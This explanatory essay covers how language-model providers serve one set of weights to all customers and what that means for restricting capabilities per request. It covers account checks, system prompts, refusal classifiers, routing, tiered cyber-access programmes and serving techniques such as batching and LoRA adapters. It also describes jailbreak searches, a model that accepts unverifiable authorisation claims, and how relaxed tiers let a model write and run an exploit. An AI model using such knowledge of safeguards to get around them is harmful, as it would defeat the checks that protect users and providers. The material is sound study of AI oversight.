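# Why language models are served to everyone through one endpoint, and why capabilities are hard to restrict request by request

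## What an endpoint is and what stands behind it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly keep the weights on servers they control. A customer's software sends text over the internet to a network address, called an endpoint, and receives the model's text back.

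A company usually runs one trained model behind the endpoint for all its customers and uses controls outside the model to decide what each customer may get. This works well enough for translation or bookkeeping, but it is more awkward for dual-use skills, which serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, the ability to find a flaw in a program helps both an engineer who wants to repair it and an intruder who wants to break in. A company might therefore want the same system to provide such a capability (something the model can do when a user prompts it well and nothing blocks it) for some requests and withhold it for others. Companies already do a version of this, mostly by checking accounts and text, without changing the model itself.

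### From the API key to the answer

Suppose a small firm writes a program that uses a model to look for mistakes in code. The program reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests from one program to another. The minimal request in Anthropic's documentation contains a secret string (the API key), the name of a model, a maximum answer length and a list of messages. The example sets the maximum at 1,024 tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

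The server uses the key to find the account and then looks up what the account may use, so an outsider can't use a restricted model just by knowing its name. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, access and the model's behaviour both depend on which organisation and project OpenAI has approved. Customers using GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for approved security teams, must also register the internet addresses their requests will come from.

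Next the server assembles the text that the model will process. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, usually comes before the user's message. Developers write system prompts for their applications (Anthropic takes the system prompt as a separate field of the request), and providers write them for their own products. Although a system prompt is only more text, it affects the model's behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the September release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat application improved the model's handling of harmful requests in tests.

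An input filter can stop a request before the model starts processing it. Some checks return an error when the request breaks a formal rule. Others use a classifier, which is a smaller model or probe, to detect whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the organisation continues, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model.

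If nothing stops the request, the model runs. Each run, called a forward pass, produces the next token. The server adds that token to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 forward passes. The hardware normally processes many customers' requests in the same pass, as a batch. Once the server has assembled the text, the computation doesn't depend on which account sent the request, so two customers who sent the same words get the same computation, apart from some randomness in the choice of tokens.

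The answer comes back in pieces, and an output filter can check it on the way. Anthropic's classifiers can cut an answer off in the middle. The customer's program is then left with the text that had already arrived, a stop reason of "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". OpenAI sometimes holds back the whole answer while it runs further checks, and the user sees nothing if the checks fail. Normally, the program gets the full text, a note that the model finished its turn and a count of the tokens used.

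Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes the ways a request can fail. Failed validation produces an error, and a classifier produces the "refusal" stop reason. The model itself may also decline, in which case the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Only this last kind of refusal comes from the weights, as a result of training. The other failures come from the deployment stack, which is everything between the user and the weights: account checks, system prompt, filters, tools and routing.

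Routing means choosing which model handles a request, and it can serve as a safeguard. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5 hands certain questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

### Address, weights and policy

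When people say that everyone gets the same model, they may mean that all customers send requests to the same address, that the same weights process all those requests, or that the same policy (the rules about what the system will do for whom) applies to all customers. A company can have any one of these without the others.

One address can lead to many sets of weights. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* lists several models behind the same interface, and the customer switches between them by changing a single field in the request. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at two and a half times the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A model can also be available at more than one address. OpenAI sells some of its models through both its own API and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

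The same weights can also be served under different policies. The clearest example is Anthropic's September release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can buy Fable, which has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Since the weights are the same, the products must differ only in the deployment stack.

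OpenAI does something similar inside a single request. Its overview of Daybreak, a programme for vetted security professionals, lists the same general-purpose models under several levels of access, with standard safeguards at one level and fewer refusals at another. When an approved customer sets the field `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue`, GPT-6 Sol refuses less; when the field is set to `standard`, the usual refusals apply. The field has no effect unless the account is approved, and OpenAI's instructions for companies also require a key from a project in which the organisation has switched Daybreak on.

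Product names are a poor guide to which weights produce an answer. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes a model ID that is an alias for a general-purpose model, by default GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards set for defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes an alias that looks just like it but leads to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work. The trade publication SiliconANGLE calls GPT-5.6-Cyber a custom version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean that selected users get separate weights. A customer who asks for Fable 5 may also get an answer from different weights, because of the handover to Opus 4.8.

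### Why companies host models instead of handing them over

Providers could instead publish the weights and let customers run the model themselves, as some developers do. One reason to keep the weights private is that a company can charge for each use of a hosted model. Shevlane (2022) argued for this on safety grounds in *Structured Access*. He used the term "structured access" for a controlled, arm's length interaction between a user and an AI system, arranged by the developer so that the user can't use the system to cause harm or get round the restrictions by altering or copying it.

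Shevlane starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool that works on the right computer. A developer who withholds part of the information to prevent misuse cannot block only some uses, because a user has either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full model. A developer also cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can watch how people use it, ban those who break the rules, withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous, and limit the number of queries so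 that nobody trains a copy on the answers.

Shevlane expected developers to treat users differently, for instance by admitting only those unlikely to misuse a model or by offering different tiers to different kinds of actor. OpenAI was already doing some of this with GPT-3, the model behind its first commercial API. It treated some uses as generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case. A hosted interface therefore allows unequal treatment, which on Shevlane's account was much of its purpose. But he placed most of the distinctions outside the model itself. He suggested, for example, that a developer who did not want its model to give medical diagnoses could leave the medical text in the training data and turn away customers who wanted diagnoses.

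He himself objected that this leaves companies deciding who may do what, when they have a commercial interest in the decision. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. He added that open release lets people use a technology but gives them no say in how others use it. The first reply depends on someone building institutions that can set those standards well.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for releasing its models' weights, has now adopted the same reasoning. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model on its website or through its API does not cover releasing the weights. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) that DeepSeek plans to test models it is considering for download with the service's protections switched off. The magazine noted that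 a filter on the company's own servers does not necessarily accompany a copy that runs elsewhere.

### How far deployed models ignore least privilege

Least privilege is the computer security principle that each user or process gets only the access its task needs. For example, a payroll clerk's login opens payroll records but not medical records. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues claim in *No More, No Less* (2026) that deployed language models "almost never" follow this principle, because a single endpoint serves all users and requests. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic give every user the same base model with identical weights. In their view, least privilege would be useful, but the obstacle is that nobody has settled what "access" means inside a language model, or how to limit it without retraining the model or running several.

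This is too strong as a description of the industry. Providers sell several models of different ability, and OpenAI was vetting applications of GPT-3 years before the paper came out in January 2026. Much of the evidence against the claim is newer than the paper, though, including the Fable and Mythos pairs. Daybreak's default access is now a clear example of least privilege. With earlier models, a request that left out the access field got the most permissive tier the account was entitled to. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, such a request gets standard safeguards, and the customer has to ask for more permissive access.

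A narrower version of the claim still holds. Rauba and colleagues know about system prompts and filters and describe the deployment stack themselves, but their objection is to what lies beneath it. They use "privilege" to mean the computation that a model can reach during a forward pass. By that measure, an anonymous Fable 5.1 customer and a vetted Mythos 5.1 customer have the same privilege whenever the shared model answers them. The Fable customer faces more filters, but the weights behind those filters contain all of Mythos's capabilities.

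### The argument that only outputs can be restricted

Rauba and colleagues also say that the field has taken for granted, without arguing for it, that nobody can switch a model's capabilities off and on for each user at the moment of use. The reasoning behind that assumption can be spelled out in four steps:

1. Separate weights for separate users cost too much, so all requests share one set.
2. The shared weights contain every capability, the dangerous ones included.
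3. What can vary from one request to the next therefore lies outside the weights.
4. So a per-request restriction can only act on outputs. It can block, refuse or rewrite text, and the model's computation stays whole.

The conclusion describes output-level control. The alternative, computation-level control, would change which internal computations the model can carry out on a given request.

Each step is open to some doubt. Step 1 is a claim about cost, and GPT-5.6-Cyber suggests that OpenAI will pay for separate weights when the customers matter enough. But that is far from giving each user their own weights, which Rauba and colleagues also consider too expensive. Step 2 describes how companies currently train models. It would no longer hold if a developer could keep a dangerous skill out of the shared weights or confine it to a removable part.

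The argument is probably weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. Routing already casts doubt on that move. When Fable 5 passes a chemistry question to Opus 4.8, both models' weights stay fixed, but a different, weaker computation produces the answer. Rauba and colleagues challenge the move directly. They propose that the server use only part of the model's weights for a given request, leaving the stored weights unchanged so that the full model is available for the next one. They have tested this on small models, with about a billion parameters or fewer, and they acknowledge that users may be able to recover what the method suppresses.

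Even if the four-step argument failed, it would still be hard to justify treating two requests differently, because the text of a request often gives no grounds for doing so. A question about a flaw in a web server reads the same whether it comes from the server's owner or an intruder. The API key identifies an account, but that account may belong to a company with thousands of customers of its own. OpenAI recommends that such companies attach an identifier for each end user but does not require it. Without these identifiers, suspicious traffic can lead to the whole organisation temporarily losing access. Leaving the judgement to the model is also a problem, because the model has only the conversation to go on. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

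## Why one set of weights is shared by all requests

The claim that separate weights for separate users cost too much rests on how the hardware produces text. Companies run large models on accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), chips that multiply large grids of numbers quickly. These chips multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them from memory, and when a model writes an answer, much of what they fetch is weights. If many users need the same weights, one fetch can serve all of them.

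### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li et al., 2023) divides the work on a request into two phases. In the prompt phase, also called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which is possible because the server already has them. The chip can therefore use each weight it fetches for many tokens. The phase ends when the model generates the first token of the answer.

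In the generation phase, or decode, the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. One step goes roughly like this:

1. The server turns the latest token into a vector (a list of numbers), x.
2. In each layer of the model, the chip fetches weight matrices from memory and multiplies. A matrix W turns x into xW.
3. Each layer also looks back at the earlier text, through a mechanism called attention.
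4. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one.

Then the next step begins, and the chip has to fetch the weights again.

Attention needs its own memory. For every token, each attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's current vector by weight matrices. To process the newest token, the layer compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their values. The earlier keys and values don't change as the answer grows, so the server keeps them in the KV cache. Kwon and colleagues calculate that in OPT, an open model with 13 billion weights, each token takes 2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes, or about 800 kilobytes. A request of 2,048 tokens can take up 1.6 gigabytes.

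A decode step shared by B requests takes at least (W + B × K) / M seconds, where W is the size of the weights in bytes, K is the size of each request's cache in bytes, and M is the number of bytes the chip can read per second. Each request's share of that time is (W/B + K) / M. If the weights fill 14 gigabytes and the chip reads 2 terabytes per second, a user alone on the chip waits at least 7 milliseconds per token for the weights. When 32 users share the step, reading the weights still takes 7 milliseconds, but each user's share is about 0.2 milliseconds. Sharing doesn't reduce the time spent reading each request's cache, because every conversation has its own.

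Measurements fit this fairly well. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) timed decode steps at different batch sizes. With short texts, a step took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 for a batch of 32, so the batch produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer texts, the time rose from 17 to 34 milliseconds, and the gain fell to 16 times. Batching did not help in this way with prompt processing (prefill), which already keeps the chip fully busy, so prefill time grew in proportion to the number of prompts.

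Users' requests stay separate within a batch. Each request is a row in a larger matrix, and the result in a row depends only on that row and the weights. In practice, the make-up of a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels (small programs that run on the chip) that remove this effect, so a token's result is the same to the last bit wherever it sits in the batch.

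### Keeping the batch full

Requests are hard to batch because they arrive at different times and vary in length. A simple server either makes early requests wait for late ones or pads short ones, which wastes computation. In 2022 a serving system called Orca introduced what most people now call continuous batching. Kwon and colleagues explain that after every step, the server removes finished requests from the batch and adds new ones, so a new request waits for one step rather than for the whole batch to finish.

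Memory then limited the size of the batch. On a GPU with 40 gigabytes, OPT's weights take 26 gigabytes and leave about 12 for caches, enough for 15,700 tokens, or seven requests of maximum length. Earlier systems made this worse by reserving a continuous block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer it might need. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in those systems held token data.

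Their remedy, PagedAttention, borrows from how operating systems manage memory. The server cuts each cache into small blocks of equal size, puts them wherever there is room and keeps a table of where they are. A request then wastes at most part of one block. Kwon and colleagues built a serving system, vLLM, around the idea and reported two to four times the throughput of Orca and another system, FasterTransformer, at the same latency.

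Later work has changed how this memory is managed. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found in *vAttention* that paging made one widely used attention kernel up to 37% slower at prefill, and proposed managing the memory without it. The DeepSeek-V4 model uses several kinds of attention, whose caches differ in size from layer to layer. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this breaks assumptions behind PagedAttention, so DeepSeek wrote its own memory layout, although it still allocates much of the cache in blocks.

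Large services now also tend to run prefill and decode on separate machines, since the two phases strain the hardware differently. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that ran a DeepSeek model this way on 96 GPUs. Each group of eight GPUs processed about 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second. DeepSeek's own newer set-up has a third stage that handles images, so the company can add machines to whichever stage needs them.

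### Reusing prompts the server has already read

Many requests begin with the same text, such as an application's system prompt. Kwon and colleagues pointed out that a provider can compute the keys and values for this text once and reuse them for every later request that begins with it. In vLLM, the tables of many requests can point to the same blocks of memory. This also works in a long conversation, where each new message follows text that the server has already processed.

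DeepSeek keeps these caches on disk. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a vendor's page, reports that users sent DeepSeek's service 608 billion input tokens over 24 hours in February 2025, and that 342 billion of them (56%) matched something in the cache. Without the cache, DeepSeek would have had to process about 2.3 times as many input tokens. Providers pass some of the saving on to customers. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens for Mistral Large 4, but $0.07 for cached ones.

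*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a newer model, shows how much engineering now goes into this. The model keeps a compressed record of the whole text and a more detailed record of the latest 128 tokens. With V4, DeepSeek stored both on disk. The detailed record took up nearly half the space but was useful only for minutes, while a conversation was active. DeepSeek now keeps the detailed record in a short-lived pool in main memory and recomputes it approximately if it is missing. The compressed record stays on disk for at least 72 hours. Moving the detailed record off disk, together with better compression, cut the disk cache to an eighth of its former size.

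### Why newer models want even bigger batches

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. A single user therefore needs only a fraction of the weights at each step, which might seem to weaken the case for sharing.

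Splitting a model into experts mostly strengthens the case for sharing one set of weights. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different tokens use different experts, so the amount of weight data to fetch grows almost in proportion to the batch size until the chips are loading nearly the whole model. Additional users share each fetch to a large extent only after that point. In V4-Pro, the router picks 6 of the 384 experts in a layer for each token. If the choices are evenly spread, each expert gets an average of one token in a batch of 64 and 32 tokens in a batch of 2,048.

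Providers respond by gathering more traffic. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that DeepSeek spreads the experts over many machines, partly because this allows much larger batches, and vLLM now supports a similar arrangement. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) suggests that large batches help because they bring the expert layers closer to the point where the chip's arithmetic, rather than its memory, limits speed. A batch of 32 was close to ideal for the small models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2023, but it would leave most of V4-Pro's experts with one token or none.

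### What a second full version costs

If a provider wants a second version of V4-Pro with a dangerous skill trained out, it needs a second full copy of the weights. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, each copy would take up 1.6 terabytes, enough to fill twenty 80-gigabyte GPUs before the server had stored any cache, and ten versions would take up 16 terabytes. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) notes that the model's experts use 4-bit weights. Nearly all the parameters are in the experts, so a copy actually takes up somewhat more than 0.8 terabytes.

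A busy provider already runs many identical copies of a model because one can't handle all the traffic. It could load a second version onto some of its machines, and this would take little extra memory if the version had enough users to keep those machines busy. The extra memory therefore matters most when a version has few users. A version for a few hundred vetted biologists needs at least one full copy, however rarely they use it.

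Splitting the traffic also requires more spare capacity. Let R be the average number of requests in progress. If users act independently, the actual number varies around R by roughly √R, so a provider who wants to turn few people away needs capacity of about R + b√R, where b sets the safety margin. Operations researchers call this square-root staffing. If the provider splits the load into k equal pools, each pool needs about R/k + b√(R/k), and the total is about R + b√(kR).

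With R = 100 and b = 2, one pool needs 120 units of capacity. Four pools of 25 need 35 units each, or 140 in total. The provider then needs about 17% more hardware to serve the same customers, because a spare machine in one pool can't serve requests sent to another.

This argument is weaker for a very large company. At R = 10,000 the totals are 10,200 and 10,400, a difference of only 2%. The formula also assumes that users act independently. Merging pools helps less if they are busy at the same hours and more if their busy hours differ. Small groups still use hardware inefficiently. A version with an average load of one request needs three units of capacity, so two-thirds of its hardware is idle on average.

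Such a version also loses the benefit of batching, which the pooling formula leaves out. If only two of its users are active at a time, each fetch of the weights is shared by two tokens, instead of 32 in a batch of 32. For rarely used versions, this is probably the greater loss.

### Adapters let one batch serve many versions

All of this assumes that a different version means a different full set of weights. There is a cheaper way to vary a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which dates from 2021, leaves the trained matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product AB is the change to W. Engineers call such a set of small matrices an adapter. The adapted layer computes

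x(W + AB) = xW + xAB.

A square matrix W of width 8,192 contains about 67.1 million numbers. In a rank-16 adapter, A is 8,192 by 16 and B is 16 by 8,192, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% as many as W.

The two sides of the equation give the same result but suit different situations. With the left-hand side, the provider adds AB to W beforehand. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but it has its own full matrix, so requests for different adapters can no longer share a fetch. With the right-hand side, the server fetches W once for the whole batch and computes xW for each request, which is most of the computation. It then adds each request's own small xAB.

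Chen and colleagues' system, Punica, uses the right-hand side. It runs one ordinary multiplication for the whole batch, while a special kernel groups the rows by adapter, multiplies each group by its own A and B, and adds the results. If a request needs an adapter that isn't on the GPU, copying it from main memory takes about 2 milliseconds, less than one decode step. Chen and colleagues found that a layer took about the same time whether all the requests in a batch used the same adapter or each used a different one.

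*Punica: Multi-Tenant LoRA Serving* compares the Punica system with several others that could batch requests only if they were for the same version of a model. When requests were spread across many versions, most of those systems' batches held one to three requests. On a 70-billion-parameter model running on eight GPUs, vLLM produced 21 to 25 tokens per second, while Punica produced 441 to 446. Across its tests, the paper reports that Punica had 12 times the throughput of the other systems and added 2 milliseconds of delay per token.

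These ratios are better read as a measure of how much throughput a server loses when its users can't share weights. If anything, they understate the loss, because Chen and colleagues didn't count the time the other systems take to switch models. The ratios aren't evidence that Punica was generally faster than vLLM, which reached 457 tokens per second when every request used the same 70-billion-parameter model.

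Shared batches also make it easier to pool GPUs. Punica sends each new request to the fullest GPU that still has room, with a limit of 32 requests per GPU. In an hour-long test on 16 GPUs, with traffic rising and then falling, the GPUs in use mostly ran full batches, and those that fell idle tended to stay idle, so the operator could have returned them to the cloud provider. This works only because any GPU can take a request for any adapter.

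Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested far more adapters in *S-LoRA*. Their system keeps all the adapters in the machine's main memory and copies only those the current batch needs to the GPU. It stores adapters and KV caches in one memory pool, in pages as long as one of the model's vectors, so a rank-16 adapter matrix takes the same space as a cache tensor covering 16 tokens. The table gives the requests per second each approach handled on one 80-gigabyte GPU, for a 7-billion-parameter model with rank-8 adapters.

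| Number of adapters | S-LoRA | Separate merged copies (vLLM) | Switching adapters between batches (PEFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory | not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by about 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. The number of adapters in use at any moment can't exceed the number of requests in the batch, so the other adapters stay in main memory. The merged copies reached the memory limit almost immediately, because five copies of the model at two bytes per parameter take up about 70 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes.

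S-LoRA looks better than it should in the PEFT column because PEFT, a general library for adapters, lacked the batching and memory management of the other systems. Sheng and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by adding merged adapters to their own system. Merging was faster with a single adapter but slower with more than two, mainly because the GPU was partly idle while switching between adapters.

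Both papers date from 2023 and tested models of at most 70 billion parameters, none of them a mixture of experts. The arithmetic for attention matrices should carry over to today's models. Adapting the experts would be harder, because each expert would need its own A and B, and a batch might need many combinations of expert and adapter. The tests measured only speed. Chen and colleagues filled their adapters with random numbers, which is fine for timing but can't show how much an adapter can change what a model is able to do.

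### What can differ within a batch

A server can treat requests in the same batch differently as long as they still share the multiplication by W. It can change a request's activations (the intermediate numbers in its row) before the multiplication, or add something to the result afterwards. The next table shows the options for request i and a square matrix of width 8,192.

| What differs | Computation for request i | Extra numbers for the request |
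|---|---|---|
| An added vector | xᵢW + vᵢ | 8,192 |
| A mask that sets some activations to zero | (mᵢ ∘ xᵢ)W | 8,192 |
| A rank-16 adapter | xᵢW + xᵢAᵢBᵢ | 262,144 |
| The base weights | xᵢWᵢ | 67,108,864 |

(The symbol ∘ means multiplying two vectors number by number.) Added vectors, masks and adapters can therefore vary from row to row with little extra work. The base weights can't, because if every request had its own W, the chip would have to fetch a full matrix for each one and batching would lose its advantage.

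A mask that switches off whole activations fits the rule, but one that switches off individual weights doesn't, because it amounts to a new matrix for each request. The server also still has to fetch the weights that one request's mask disables, since the other requests in the batch need them. To run in a mixed batch, a proposal like that of Rauba and colleagues, in which each request uses only part of the weights, has to take one of the low-overhead forms. So does an adapter that works as a permission and that the server attaches only for approved accounts. Even these forms can require new software, as Punica and S-LoRA both needed new kernels before their adapters could share a batch efficiently.

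Even changes that add little computation to a batch interfere with the reuse of cached prompts. A cached key or value depends on the weights that produced it and on the token's vector at that layer, which depends on the layers below and on all the earlier tokens. If an adapter alters layer 10 of a 60-layer model, the vectors that reach layer 11 change, and so do the keys and values there and in every layer above. A prefix that the server cached with the plain model then no longer matches what the adapted model would have computed. A mask or an added vector causes the same mismatch.

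The server has to label each cached prefix with the model variant that produced it, so ten variants need ten caches of the same system prompt. A popular variant needs little extra computation, because the server processes the prompt once and can reuse the result for as long as the cache lasts. The extra computation is greater for rarely used variants, whose caches may expire between requests, and when the server changes a user's restrictions in the middle of a conversation. If a filter flags the twentieth message and the server switches on a mask, the model has to process the previous nineteen again with the mask on. Mistral charges ten times as much for uncached input as for cached input.

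Some changes avoid the problem. If an adapter acts only on the last few layers, the caches for the layers below stay valid, and if the server applies a change only to new tokens, it can keep the old cache. The server might also accept some mismatch between the cache and the changed model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash deliberately recomputes the detailed record of recent tokens only approximately, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports hardly any loss in answer quality. But the weights are the same throughout in that case, so only quality is at stake. A restriction is harder, because keys and values from the unrestricted model may contain results of the computation that the restriction was supposed to prevent.

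## What it costs to run separate versions, and who does

A company that runs a second set of weights has to pay for extra hardware, and also for training the new version, testing it, fixing its faults and supporting the customers who build on it. OpenAI hasn't said what most of this work costs, but its developer documentation and system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) describe it. OpenAI is also the clearest example of a laboratory that does this work. It has offered separate versions of its models for cybersecurity since April 2026.

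### The work behind a second version

Little is public about what it costs to train a separate version. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company built on its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no figures for computing time or data. The extra training probably cost little compared with the training of Sol. OpenAI even makes variants for testing. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a "railfree" checkpoint (a saved set of weights) of Sol that SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested for dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI had presumably trained this checkpoint to refuse less.

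In testing for the GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's older A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests). A thousand A100s would take about 29 days to do this much work.

How much testing a second version needs depends on what it is for. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, where Critical is the highest level and High is the next. To rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI had Sol spend days at a time trying to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-defended software. It then applied the result to Terra and Luna, because they are smaller and did worse on simpler tests. That shortcut doesn't work for a version trained to be better at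 hacking, so OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber separately before launch. It rated that model High but not Critical, and promised to publish a system card with further results later.

Test results also go out of date. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it evaluated safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and capability at the highest. The system card for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has a change log, which shows that OpenAI revised some alignment tests within three weeks of the launch and added Astra's results on the new ones (OpenAI, 2026). Every extra version has to go through each of these rounds, unless the company accepts gaps. OpenAI already accepts some gaps. For example, it tests new models by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with them, but it ran this test on only one model in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol.

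A company that runs separate versions of a model has to fix some faults more than once. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, makes a fix and tests again. A fix to a text filter can protect every model behind that filter, but engineers have to repeat a fix to the weights for each version. Some filters also depend on the weights. OpenAI runs Sol and Terra with activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal numbers as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. Further training changes those numbers, so engineers would at least have to check a classifier made for Sol before relying on it for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI doesn't publish how much engineering time such repairs take.

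Specialised training can also make a model worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI thinks is because it sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.

Customers who build software on a model need it to stay the same, so OpenAI offers snapshots, which are fixed versions they can lock in. Each snapshot then has to be kept running. Versions of the same generation can also differ in ways that affect customers' software. Daybreak Blue, the access tier that runs on Sol, takes up to 922,000 tokens of input, while OpenAI gives a limit of 272,000 for Daybreak Red, which runs on GPT-5.6-Cyber. A program that sends a large codebase to Blue in one piece would need changes before it could use Red. The number of models to maintain also grows with each generation. Keeping both a general and a specialised line for three generations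 means maintaining six models.

Selling through other companies' clouds adds further work. Amazon Bedrock lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber separately, with a launch date two days after OpenAI's announcement, and only eligible customers can use it. Neither company has published what this extra work costs. Selling through other clouds also makes supervision harder. OpenAI warns in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request on third-party platforms. It may therefore limit permissive models there, and also for customers with zero data retention, whose requests it doesn't store.

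### Models that differ by price

Providers offer most of their models to give customers a choice of price and performance, not to restrict what they can do. OpenAI sells Sol as its flagship, Terra as a cheaper option, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest of the three. Customers choose a model based on their budget and the difficulty of the task, or an automatic router chooses for them by estimating how hard each request is and sending easy ones to a cheaper model.

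These models also need training, testing and support, but they have a large market and reduce the cost of each answer. They require less knowledge of the customer, because a router has to assess only the request. If it chooses the wrong model, the user gets a poor answer or the company wastes some computing time. When versions differ by who is allowed to use them, the company has to judge the person, and a mistake can give an attacker the capability the company meant to withhold.

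A cheaper model isn't necessarily safe. OpenAI rates Sol, Terra and Luna all as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Offering models at different prices can still help with safety. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they get in the way of harmless users. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI lets people retry a prompt on a less capable model, much as Claude Fable 5 passes some questions to Opus 4.8.

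### OpenAI's versions for cybersecurity

OpenAI started its cyber programme in February 2026 to relax safeguards for people whose identity it had checked. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent harm had created friction for good-faith work. The programme has since added models with their own weights.

| 2026 | Version or tier | Weights | Safeguards | Who gets it |
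|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access for Cyber, launched with GPT-5.3-Codex | General model | Less friction for security work | Verified users |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fine-tuned from GPT-5.4 | Fewer restrictions | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview) | Trained to be more permissive | Stronger checks on users and accounts | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
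| August | Daybreak Blue | Same as GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber filters relaxed or removed | Approved defenders |
| August | Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Trained further from Sol | Reduced, with monitoring | Approved users doing advanced research and testing |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Trained for security work | Extra monitoring and account security | Selected Red customers first |

In April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals could verify their identity online and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative. Those approved could use the existing models with fewer interruptions. The highest tiers could also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further on selected material) to refuse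 less and to reverse-engineer compiled software without its source code.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit and suggested a scanner instead, or a filter flagged the chat. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted that request and broke into a test service.

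At that stage the models differed mostly in which requests they would carry out. OpenAI said it had trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. The full version was also more capable. SQ Magazine reported that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5.
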